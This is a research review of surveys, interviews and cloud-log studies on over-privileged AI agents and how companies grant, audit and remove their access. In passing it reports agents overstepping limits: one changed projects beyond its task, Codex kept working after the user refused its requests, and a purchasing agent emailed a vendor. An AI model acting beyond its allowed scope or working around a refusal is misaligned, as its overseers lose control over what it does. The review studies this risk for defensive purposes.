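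A developer's personal rule about which requests to refuse also leaves the agent's permissions in place. A developer may intend to refuse any request for passwords but run the agent from an account that can read them. The rule then protects the passwords only if the agent asks first and the developer notices what it is asking for. About half of the respondents (50.5%) said they set limits before the agent started, and those limits don't depend on the developer's attention later.

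Several interviewees relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and three said they paid less attention to requests inside one. This is sensible if the sandbox contains little of value. But a sandbox can give an agent access to much more than its task requires. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too.

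Trust had a similar effect. Some interviewees watched an agent less closely after it had done well several times, as did 31.8% of survey respondents. A good record on ordinary tasks is some evidence of competence but little evidence of how the agent would respond to instructions planted by an attacker. One interviewee trusted the tool while doubting that it always did what it claimed.

Some interviewees checked less when they were short of time. One who had to deliver something in three hours described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when in a hurry. A third complained that having to click "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. These accounts fit the idea of a compliance budget, and the third also fits the prediction that friction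 leads people to grant broader access. There were too few interviews to show how often this happens.

One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex then stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Many respondents seemed to want narrower access, as long as it took less effort. Of the 107, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and one wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned from those approvals could keep granting access that a user had approved only because they were tired.

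### Managers, deadlines and the power to refuse

Developers decide only part of an agent's access. Security and platform teams often create the accounts and roles, and few interview studies have examined how they do this for agents or who can refuse a request for access.

*Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) reports that senior leaders often encourage teams to restructure their products around agents. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, several participants said that pressure to ship quickly at work discouraged the extra effort needed to use them securely. Such pressure makes delays harder to accept, so it should make granting broad access more attractive, but neither finding shows that it led to a particular grant.

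People who oversee AI in companies, interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), raised concerns about "Agent Sprawl" and "Permission Inheritance" and stressed the need for inventories of agents. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, reports interviews with 32 people from 27 organizations. They described widespread informal use of public chatbots but reported no evidence of unapproved agents. If they were right, someone approved every agent in those organizations and had a chance to limit its access. However, the participants were mostly managers and specialists, who might not know about an agent on an engineer's laptop.

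The older studies remain more informative about who can refuse access. Bauer and colleagues interviewed one administrator who rejected every exception and two who rarely allowed any, all at organizations that took security very seriously. Ralf, at a larger nonprofit, bargained instead. He would create a special folder once but didn't want to do it five times. At the investment bank, the IT team had to persuade business groups to accept its new system for managing roles, because the bank's culture didn't let IT impose one. Sinclair and colleagues also found that employees in large firms often had several managers, which made it unclear who should approve access. When no credible manager was available, IT could end up giving people whatever they asked for.

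People who check access requests carefully may still not check whether the access is necessary. The implementers in Bauer's study verified that a requester had the authority to ask, and most kept the emails in case of trouble later. This protected them from blame, but a manager with full authority can still request far more access than an agent needs.

The survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues can't fill this gap, because its respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and it didn't record their seniority or the size of their companies. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), based on 16 practitioners at 12 companies, cautions that practitioners' accounts may not describe a whole organization, particularly a large one whose units use different tools. For example, a developer who never gives a coding agent root access may work for a company where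 another team's agent has administrator rights on every server.

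## Surveys of companies that deploy agents

Several surveys published in 2026 asked security and IT leaders how much access their companies' agents get and who controls it. These leaders should have a wider view than a single developer, who sees only a few of the agents. Most of the surveys reported practices or opinions that point to excess access, and many described pressure to deploy quickly, borrowed accounts and unclear responsibility. But nearly all the sponsors sell products that control access, and some of their explanations go well beyond the answers they collected.

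### How much access companies grant

For Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), a research firm telephoned 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025. Teleport sells software that controls access to infrastructure. The firm asked how the access that companies gave AI systems compared with what a person would get for the same task. AI systems had slightly more access at 51% of companies and significantly more at 19%, for a total of 70%, Teleport's headline figure.

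That figure covers more than agents. Teleport polled US leaders and also counted incident detection and compliance automation as AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Comparing an AI system's access with a person's is also an imperfect test of excess, because employees accumulate unneeded access too. An AI system with the same access as an employee may still have too much.

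Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, asked more directly whether access matched the task. It surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents. According to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, they worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives their answers about how agents get access:

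| Access that agents receive | Share of 202 respondents |
|---|---|
| Only what the task requires | 32.7% |
| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad standing access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| All the permissions of whoever deployed the agent | Nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | Almost 9% |

Cequence's announcement describes the other two-thirds as running on broad standing permissions, but only 46% of respondents gave either of those answers. According to TechInformed, the question was about new agents, so the answers are evidence that agents start with too much access and don't show how much they gain later.

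The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry association, ran two more surveys. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on one of them, which 228 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. 53% of respondents somewhat agreed and 21% strongly agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The 74% total is close to Teleport's figure, but it measures opinion, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

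The other survey asked whether agents exceeded their intended permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports 445 responses from September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for agents, financed the survey and helped write the questions. The headline figure is that 53% had seen agents exceed their permissions, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) explains that these respondents said it happened "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% said it never happened. Zenity's chief executive called violations routine for nine in ten organizations, which overstates the result, because more than half of respondents reported them only occasionally or sometimes.

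CSA gives the example of a purchasing agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one to ask for a quote. The agent's account must have allowed the email, so the company had probably granted more access than it intended. But an agent can also misuse a permission it needs, for example by emailing the wrong vendor, so 53% isn't the share of companies whose agents have more access than they need.

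### Confidence and practice

EMA's respondents were much more confident than their practices seem to justify. Only 33% limited new agents to the access the task required, but 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents didn't have more access than they needed. So at least 61% had this confidence without limiting new agents in this way.

The contradiction is weaker than it seems because the 94% combines 48.5% who were very confident with 45.5% who were somewhat confident. A leader whose team regularly reviews broad access could reasonably be somewhat confident. But at least 16% of respondents were very confident even though they didn't limit agents to the access a task needs, which is harder to defend.

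Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, told SecureWorld that such confidence usually reflects compliance, meaning that a company has a policy, people follow the process, and everyone assumes the result is secure. His explanation is plausible, but he based it on his own experience rather than on respondents' answers.

Respondents seem less confident when asked about something an outsider could check. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems accessed data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took. In another CSA survey, commissioned by the identity company Strata, 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behavior or access controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

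Two surveys from Okta, which sells identity software, suggest that the answer also depends on who is asked. In the March survey for *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 90% of 292 executives, including chief executives, technology chiefs and vice presidents, were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. In the survey for *Global CISO Insights 2026*, which the same research firm completed in June, only 47% of 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives were confident they could identify every agent. The wording and the mix of countries also differed, so seniority and job title can't explain the whole gap.

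Still, the difference between executives and security chiefs matters because executives approve agents more often. In EMA's survey, chief information or technology officers approved deployments at 54.5% of organizations and security chiefs at 15.8%. If general executives are more confident than security staff, the people who approve agents at most organizations may be underestimating the chance of misuse.

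Many companies also skip the permission review that could correct this. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which only 43% of organizations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed such a review.

### Pressure to deploy quickly

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on pressure to loosen access controls. Delinea, which sells identity security, commissioned a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries whose organizations were using or piloting AI. Ninety percent reported that security teams faced some pressure to loosen controls for AI-driven automation, but only about 20% called the pressure strong. The company's announcement, *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams to Loosen Identity* (Ordman, 2026), leads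 with the 90% figure.

Fewer than a third of respondents said their organization consistently enforced its security requirements when they conflicted with speed. A quarter said it made exceptions case by case, and another quarter said it temporarily disabled controls or granted standing privileges. Delinea merged those last two answers because an outside expert said nobody ever turns the controls back on. Leaving controls off may well be common, but the survey didn't measure it.

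Many security teams seem to accept excess access knowingly. In Delinea's survey, 73% of respondents agreed that standing access for agents and other non-human identities increases risk, while 74% agreed that it was necessary to keep systems running as expected. At least 47% agreed with both statements. The survey also found that 68% of respondents thought security teams often accept standing access under operational pressure. The economic account would predict this when a team sees the cost of an interruption more clearly than the cost of a breach.

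When asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, 25% of respondents chose concerns about performance or reliability, 18% chose business expectations for speed, and 15% said they lacked viable alternatives. Deadlines are therefore only part of the problem, and giving teams more time may not relieve their fear that narrower access will break something.

Other surveys support the idea that companies often deploy agents before they have controls in place. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organizations plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". This resembles the earlier explanation of why organizations are slow to remove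 access, but it is his opinion, and his company sells security controls.

Of the security chiefs Okta surveyed, 48% said their organization put innovation ahead of security. The figure was 61% at organizations that had only begun to discover how they were using AI. Only 31% of all respondents felt they fully agreed with their executives and board on how much AI risk to accept. The barriers to securing AI they cited most often were poor visibility into AI identities (48%), limited budgets and staff (39%), and separation between AI and security teams (33%). Putting more pressure on a security team won't help much if it has too few people to review each agent.

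Slow approvals can also encourage people to work around the rules. In Okta's March survey, 52% of the office workers had used AI tools without approval. The most common reasons were that using their own accounts was easier (80%) and that their team considered it normal (78%), while 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult. This is only indirect evidence for the prediction about friction, because the workers were choosing a tool, possibly a chatbot, rather than deciding how much access to give an agent.

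Survey results differ widely on how often people bypass controls. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* describes an Akeyless survey of 400 IT and security leaders, more than 80% of whom said developers bypass access controls. Akeyless sells credential management. In Delinea's survey, about 11% said people bypassed controls through unapproved use when security and speed conflicted. Both results can be right, because a company where developers occasionally bypass a control may still make most exceptions openly.

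Surveys also suggest that security teams slow agents down. The trade magazine 24x7 reports a survey by Apono, another access-control vendor, in which 98% of cybersecurity respondents said security and data concerns had delayed agent projects, reduced their scope or added reviews. In EMA's survey, 67.8% of respondents had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. These figures are consistent with the reports of excess access, because a company can delay an agent for months and still launch it with a broad role. The delays may even add to the pressure to grant excess access.

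### Borrowed identities and unclear ownership

Many companies let agents use identities created for someone or something else. In Baron's survey, 52% of respondents said their agents typically used an application or workload identity (an account for a piece of running software), 43% a shared service account, 36% a dedicated identity and 31% a person's identity. Respondents could choose several answers, so a company that used a shared account for one agent and dedicated identities for the rest could appear in both groups.

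A separate question covered how companies determined an agent's access. Only 18% based it on the agent's own permissions, while 23% used the permissions of the person making the request and 11% used a shared account. Another 25% relied on predefined rules or automation logic, which could be narrow or broad. More than half (52%) said agents at least sometimes inherited access originally meant for a person or another system.

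The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) argues that when an agent borrows an identity, it also gets that identity's permissions. This explains the excess access but not why teams let agents borrow identities.

Baron suggests that setup effort is one reason. About a third of respondents (32%) didn't know how long it took to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, but three-quarters of those who gave an estimate said at least a day. Setting up a separate, narrow identity would cost $640 if it took one extra day at $80 an hour. In the earlier example, 40 excess permissions cost the team an expected $200 a year and everyone together $2,000, so the work would be worthwhile for the company but not for the team. The survey didn't cover how much of this effort a shared account would save, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

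Other surveys give lower figures for credential sharing. In EMA's survey, 3% of respondents said agents shared or inherited credentials, while 54.5% said they required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. Another 32.2% required one but didn't enforce this consistently, so some of their agents presumably shared accounts too. In Okta's June survey, 21% used shared credentials or broad service accounts to govern agents' access, and 20% left this to the team that deployed each agent.

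Borrowed identities can also make it harder to know who did what. Baron's report shows that 68% of respondents couldn't distinguish agents' actions from people's *very* clearly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) overstates this result by describing the 68% as unable to tell the two apart.

Baron also concludes that no single team owns agents' identity and access. That is true across companies, since respondents variously named security (28%), development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) or the identity team (9%) as the primary owner. But only 9% said their own company had no clear owner.

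Responsibility for an agent's unintended actions was less clear, with 15% of respondents unsure who was accountable and 9% saying several teams shared responsibility. Zenity's survey also asked about ownership of individual agents, which is more relevant to removing access. Only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and 34% said between about a quarter and a half did. A company may have a department in charge of agents but nobody who knows why a particular agent can write to the payroll database.

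Many companies also lack a formal process for removing agents they no longer use. Only 21% had one in a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey for Token Security, which sells security for agents. Going by TechInformed's description of the question in a survey cited by Cequence, 31% of respondents said that most of their agent pilots that didn't reach production were paused, discontinued or abandoned. Cequence presents the figure as a share of pilots and says that many left working credentials behind, but EMA's published figures don't include the number of leftover credentials.

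None of these surveys tests whether agents without an owner keep unused access longer than agents with one. Cloud records would be a more reliable source for that comparison than managers' memories.

### Teleport's claim about incidents

In Teleport's survey, 76% of companies whose AI systems had more access than they needed had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of companies whose systems had access appropriate to the task. The first rate is about 4.5 times the second. Teleport (2026) announced that over-privileged AI systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher, and Pitts (2026) says in *2026 Research*, an article on the company's blog, that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to that factor.

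The ratio compares the shares of companies with at least one incident. A company with one incident counts the same as a company with 20, so the data don't support the announcement's claim that over-privileged companies had 4.5 times more incidents.

Teleport didn't publish the size of each group, but its overall incident rate of 59% allows an estimate. If x is the share of companies in the over-privileged group, then

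76x + 17(1 − x) = 59

and x is about 71%. This is very close to the 70% who said AI had more access than a person would get, so Teleport probably used that question to form the groups. If so, a company that gave both its employees and its AI systems too much access would have counted as practicing least privilege. A 70/30 split gives roughly these numbers:

| Group | Companies | Companies with a confirmed or suspected incident |
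|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI | 144 | 109 |
| Appropriate access | 61 | 10 |

The ratio is imprecise because only about 10 companies in the second group were affected. If the companies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2.5 to 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The definition of an incident is a bigger problem because it includes suspected incidents. Only 35% of companies had a confirmed incident, while another 24% suspected one but couldn't prove it. Someone who already thinks an AI system has too much access may be quicker to blame it for an unexplained fault. In the worst case for Teleport's claim, all of the roughly 49 companies with suspected incidents were in the over-privileged group. Counting only confirmed incidents would then leave a weaker but still substantial association, with rates of about 42% in the over-privileged group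 and 17% in the other, a ratio of 2.5.

The number of AI systems a company runs could explain more of the gap. Suppose every system has a 6% chance of causing an incident, regardless of its access. A company with three systems then has a 17% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 23 has a 76% chance. If over-privileged companies ran about eight times as many systems, they could show the gap Teleport reported even if access had no effect. An average difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could easily account for part of the gap.

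Teleport uses this explanation for other results. Financial companies had the highest incident rate of any industry, at 84%, and Teleport suggests they are further along in adopting AI. Companies that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, and Pitts suggests confident companies are more likely to have deployed complex agents. The same could be true of companies that grant more access. Teleport calls access the most predictive factor it found, but it compared one factor at a time, so its report can't show whether access would still matter among companies that use similar amounts of AI.

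Company size could have a similar effect, since the surveyed companies had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees and larger companies have more systems that can fail. Differences in monitoring could distort the result in either direction. Companies that monitor their AI closely may discover more of both their excess access and their incidents, which would exaggerate the gap. But if companies with least privilege also have better monitoring, they would find more of their incidents, and the true gap would be larger than the one Teleport reported.

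The order of events is also unclear, because each respondent described access and incidents in the same interview. Some may have learned only when they investigated an incident that an AI system had too much access. Others may have narrowed access after an incident, which would make least privilege look less effective than it is.

Least privilege almost certainly prevents some incidents, since an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have. To measure how many, researchers could narrow the access of randomly chosen agents, leave the rest unchanged and monitor both groups the same way. They would need to determine each agent's access from IAM records and apply one definition of an incident to all agents. If 6% of agents normally caused an incident in a year and narrower access halved that rate, the study would need about 750 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.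 The researchers could also check whether each incident involved a permission the agent didn't need.

Teleport also attributes AI systems' excessive access to static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived tokens. It cites an incident rate of 67% at companies that rely heavily on these credentials, compared with 47% at companies that rely on them less. Because this comparison measures incidents rather than access, Teleport would still have to show that companies with more static credentials also grant broader permissions.

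### Why the percentages differ

The surveys count different events as incidents, although their incident rates look similar at first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, EMA counted any action outside an agent's intended scope, including near misses.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CSA for Token Security, from Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
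| EMA for Cequence, from Infosecurity Magazine | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% |
| Teleport | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| Okta, March | An AI-related security issue or close call in the past year | 58% |
| CSA for Zenity, from Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Teleport | A confirmed AI-related incident | 35% |
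| EMA for Cequence, from Infosecurity Magazine | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |

EMA's figure falls from 65% to 29% when limited to cases with a measurable impact, and Teleport's falls from 59% to 35% when suspected cases are excluded. The choice of which cases to count can therefore change a survey's result by more than the headline figures differ between surveys.

The figures on excess access vary for similar reasons. Teleport asked respondents to compare agents' access with a person's, Baron asked whether they agreed with a general statement, and EMA asked about the practice for new agents. EMA's question is probably the most useful because it is about what the company does, although a respondent may know the official policy better than the agents' actual roles.

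The surveys also covered different groups. EMA excluded organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, Teleport excluded those with fewer than 500, and CSA accepted organizations of all sizes. A third of the security chiefs Okta surveyed were in the UK and 14% were in the US, whereas 71% of EMA's respondents worked for organizations headquartered in North America. None of the surveys gives a reliable rate for companies in general.

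Survey sponsors have an interest in results that make access look poorly controlled. Aembit and Zenity helped write the questions for their surveys, and sponsors' announcements usually lead with the most alarming version of an answer. The answers may still be accurate, since respondents had little reason to make their own companies look careless. Deloitte, which sells consulting services, surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% said their organization had a mature way of governing agents. That result is consistent with the vendors' surveys, but a company can have immature governance without giving any agent too much access.

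## Cloud records of granted and used permissions

Security companies have used cloud providers' records to compare granted and used permissions across hundreds of organizations, so their figures don't depend on how well managers know their own systems. They usually find that identities use a small fraction of the permissions they hold. The measured fraction depends on how much of the log the security company reads and how it counts permissions.

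### Comparing the list with the log

An auditor starts with the policies that define which operations the identity may perform on which resources. Policies often contain wildcards, which stand for groups of operations. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) gives an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in which one short entry grants all 106 operations of the S3 storage service. The auditor has to replace each wildcard with the operations it covers before counting the granted permissions.

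The auditor then reads the activity log for a chosen period, often 90 days, and marks the permissions the identity used. The unmarked ones make up the permission gap. Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes a tool that automates these steps. The user picks the period from a list, and the tool recommends which permissions to keep and remove.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor reviews a reporting agent on June 15. The agent has 20 permissions:

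- 4 that it uses every week
- 1 that it uses on the first day of each month
- 1 that it uses on the first day of each quarter
- 1 that it uses each January to archive the previous year's records
- 1 that it used last October for a data migration, which is now finished
- 12 that it has never used

The agent will need seven of these again, so the true excess is 13. An auditor who relies on the log alone gets a different number for every period in this table:

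| Days of log | Used | Unused | Unused but needed later | Used but no longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 | 5 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 90 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| 365 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 1 |

If the team removes every permission unused for 60 days, the agent will fail on July 1, when its quarterly task is due. If the team checks 90 days of the log instead, the agent keeps the access it needs for the quarterly task but loses the access it needs for the January archive. Checking a full year preserves access for both, but the agent also keeps the permission from the migration.

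Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat this as a problem of prediction. They generate a policy from an observation period and test it on the operation period that follows, using 4.7 million entries from AWS logs. Two rates measure the errors:

true positive rate = permissions granted and used ÷ all permissions the identity used or tried to use

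false positive rate = permissions granted but not used ÷ all permissions the identity did not use

A policy with a low true positive rate blocks work, and one with a high false positive rate leaves excess access. Over the year after the review, the reporting agent will need seven of its permissions and not the other 13. A policy based on 60 days of its log would have a true positive rate of 5/7, or 71%, and a false positive rate of zero. With 90 days, the true positive rate rises to 86%. With a full year, it reaches 100%, but the false positive rate is 1/13, or 8%.

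The better choice depends on the cost of each error. In the earlier economic example, an excess permission cost everyone affected a combined average of $50 a year, and a missing one caused a $400 delay. Removing the 13 excess permissions would save $650 in the first year. A cleanup based on 60 days would also cause two delays, which cost $800, for a net loss of $150. One based on 90 days would save a net $250, and one based on a full year would save $600 without any delay.

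A year of records is often unavailable, though, because many agents are only a few months old. The team could read 90 days of records and make exceptions for rare tasks such as the January archive, but somebody would have to remember those tasks. In the investment bank's review described earlier, some employees gave up access they needed because they didn't recognize it.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on AWS policies, assumes that a policy should allow only the permissions an application has been observed using. This assumption is reasonable for a program that does the same job every night, but much less so for an agent whose tasks vary.

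Counting resources is harder than counting operations. Sanders and Yue note that a file system allows too many possible file names to count usefully, so they scored only the resources that appeared in the logs. But an auditor who counts only operations will miss some excess access. If an agent may read 50 storage folders and reads one, its permission to read counts as used, even though it doesn't need the other 49.

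### Unit 42's 99% and Microsoft's 1%

*Identity and Access Management*, a 2022 report from Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, covered more than 680,000 identities (both people and software) in 18,000 cloud accounts at over 200 organizations. It classed 99% of the identities as overly permissive, meaning they held permissions they hadn't used in the past 60 days.

This is a very strict test. The reporting agent would fail it even after a perfect cleanup, because on June 15 it would still hold its quarterly and January permissions, which it hadn't used in the previous 60 days. The 99% figure is good evidence that nearly every identity holds at least one permission it hasn't used lately, but it doesn't show how many. It is also a share of identities, though Computer Weekly's *Universal IAM policy failings put cloud environments at risk* reported it as a share of organizations.

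Unit 42 found that cloud providers' ready-made policies granted 2.5 times as many permissions as the policies customers wrote themselves. Ready-made policies made up 43% of the policies in use on AWS and 87% on Azure, and full administrator access was among the most frequently used of them on both platforms. But for every type of policy, identities used less than 4% of the permissions granted, so replacing a provider's policy with a custom one doesn't bring an identity close to least privilege.

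Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments across AWS, Azure and Google Cloud and concluded that identities used only 1% of the permissions granted to them. The report classes an identity as inactive if it has used no permissions in 90 days, but doesn't state the period over which it measured the 1%.

Administrator access probably explains much of this figure. More than half of the identities were "super admins", which hold every permission on every resource, and the three platforms had more than 40,000 permissions in total. Even a super admin that used 400 different permissions would have used only 1%. The percentage can also fall without anyone granting anything new, because providers add permissions as they launch services. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the total at 51,000, of which 400 is 0.8%.

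The 2024 report covered 209 million identities and found that they used 2% of their permissions, or 3% for identities that belong to software. This isn't good evidence that the gap had narrowed, because rounding alone could turn 1.4% into 1% and 1.6% into 2%, and the sample had changed from risk assessments to customers of Microsoft's permissions product. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) gave a different statistic, that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* reports that Permiso, another security company, found that users and roles used 5.3% of their permissions in 2022. The used share varies across these results but is small in all of them.

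Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks both sell tools that find unused permissions. Companies that use these tools may take security more seriously than most, or they may have sought help because they had lost control of access. It isn't possible to tell from the records which effect is larger, so the percentages describe these customers, not companies in general. The percentages also cover more than agents. Microsoft's category for software identities, for example, includes virtual machines, ordinary applications and scripts.

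### Estimating need from source code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who work at a university, used public GitHub projects instead of customer data or logs. They analyzed 789 applications made up of small programs that run on AWS. Their tool found every call to a cloud service in the source code, looked up the permissions each call required, and compared these with the permissions in the application's policies. Because the tool reads the code, it counts a call that runs once a year the same as one that runs every minute.

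On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55, or about 0.4%. But the tool detected unneeded permissions in only 47.7% of them, leaving 52.3% with no detected excess, compared with Unit 42's 1%. Part of the difference may come from the choice of projects, since developers who publish their code know that others will see the policies. Part probably comes from the method, because a log-based audit with a 60-day window counts permissions for rare tasks as excess, while code analysis doesn't.

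The very high average comes largely from wildcards. Applications that used them had an average over-privilege ratio 274 times as high as those that didn't. The ratio was also higher when all of an application's programs shared one policy, at about 96 compared with 3.6 when each had its own. In one task-management application, five programs shared six permissions, including permission to delete records, although each program needed only one. A team creates the same kind of excess when all its agents use one service account.

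This method would work less well for agents. The source code shows which tools an agent could call, but the ones it does call depend on the language model and the task. Analyzing the code would therefore show only the most access an agent might need across all its tasks.

### Roles that AI services can use

Tenable (2026), which sells cloud security software, analyzed cloud environments that its product scanned between April and October 2025, and continued collecting some of the AI data until December. It found that in 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with excessive permissions of critical or high severity. A service that assumes a role gets that role's permissions, so an agent running on the service could use all of them.

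Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) also reports that the risk was critical at 13% of organizations. An organization counts if it has even one such role, so neither percentage measures how many agents have too much access. Tenable's announcement (2026) describes these as administrative permissions that are "rarely audited". Scans of roles and permissions are poor evidence that audits are rare, because a company can review a role and decide to leave it unchanged.

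Tenable also looked at default execution roles, which a service uses to do its work unless the customer chooses another role. On Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models and agents, 70% of the default roles for agents were inactive, as were 73% of the default roles on SageMaker, a service for building machine-learning models. Of these records, the Bedrock figure relates most directly to agents. It is consistent with teams trying out an agent, losing interest and leaving its role in place, although some of the roles may belong to agents that run only occasionally.

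An inactive role may not be broad, and an attacker needs another way into the account before using it. But deleting a role that no agent uses should be much easier than narrowing one that an agent depends on, so if most default agent roles are idle, many companies haven't done even the easier cleanup.

An average of 49% of the most powerful identities, those with administrator rights or a way to obtain them, had gone unused for 90 days. A few of these are probably emergency accounts, but it is unlikely that all of them are.

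### What Tenable's 52% measures

Tenable's 52% figure has appeared with two meanings. The company's blog post says that 52% of non-human identities have critical excessive permissions, but Information Security Buzz quotes Brinton Taylor, a marketing manager at Tenable, as saying that "52% of organizations possess" such identities.

The share of organizations with a dangerous identity can be very different from the share of identities that are dangerous. Suppose 100 organizations have 1,000 non-human identities each. If 52 of the organizations have one dangerous identity each and the rest have none, 52 of the 100,000 identities are dangerous, compared with 52,000 if 52% of all identities are dangerous.

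Taylor's version is very probably right. The caption in Tenable's report is about organizations that have non-human identities with critical excess, and the chart in the blog post is also labeled as a chart of organizations. Only the blog post's text differs, and it shows another sign of confusion by using 37% both for the human counterpart to the 52% and for the share of over-privileged non-human identities that are inactive. The body of the report doesn't settle the question, since it describes non-human identities only as a "higher risk (52%)" than human ones (37%).

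On this reading, about half of organizations have at least one non-human identity with critical excess, compared with 37% that have at least one such human identity. That gap is weak evidence that software gets broader access than people do, because Microsoft counted ten software identities for every human one, which gives organizations many more chances to grant one of them too much access.

### Defaults

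If defaults dominate, as the economic account predicts, companies should mostly keep whatever access a cloud provider sets up for them. The newest evidence comes from Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which covers thousands of organizations that use the company's monitoring and security products. More than one in five used a cloud-hosted AI service in September 2026. A program can sign in to these services with a long-lived key or with a short-lived credential tied to its own identity, and the providers differ in how they present the choice:

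| Service | How organizations get a long-lived key | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Foundry | Azure creates keys with each resource | 97% of organizations keep this default |
| Google's Gemini | The customer creates one | Nearly half of users have adopted them |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer creates one | 17% of users have adopted them |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. For Azure, Datadog counted organizations where the keys were available, whether or not anyone used them, while for the other two platforms it counted only organizations that used them. A default key also can't explain the difference between Gemini and Bedrock, so convenience or the providers' instructions must matter as well.

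These keys are a problem more because of how long they last than because of what they open. They give access to an AI model but don't by themselves open a company's databases. A thief can resell that access for as long as the key stays valid.

Older data from the same company show a more direct link between defaults and broad permissions. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that 33% of virtual machines on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions through a default service account, with 13% able to edit nearly everything in their project and another 20% able to read all of its stored data. On AWS, fewer than 1% of virtual machines had administrator rights, but more than 18% had too much access of some kind.

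Narrow defaults seem to persist too, at least for new resources. Microsoft began blocking public access to new Azure storage accounts by default in November 2023, and the share of storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. Amazon made a similar change in April 2023, but the share of public storage on AWS barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.48%. A new default doesn't change existing resources, so its effect on the totals can take years to appear.

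None of this shows why companies keep a default. One company in the 97% may never have noticed that its Azure keys exist, and a reminder might be enough. Another may have dozens of programs that would stop working without the keys, and it would have to rewrite them.

### Aging keys and unused access

Datadog found that long-lived keys are getting older on AWS and Google Cloud. Among AWS users with an active key, the share with a key more than three years old rose from 20% to 30% between 2023 and 2026. An AWS user is a type of account that both people and programs can use. For Google Cloud service accounts, the share rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period, while Azure's share has fallen since 2024.

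The share of old keys can rise even if their number doesn't. Suppose 1,000 users have keys and 200 of the keys are more than three years old. If a company replaces 330 of the newer keys with short-lived credentials and leaves the old ones alone, the old keys' share rises from 20% to 30%, even though the company has become safer. But 43% of AWS users with keys had one created in the past year, and new keys lower the share of old ones, so the number of old keys is probably rising too.

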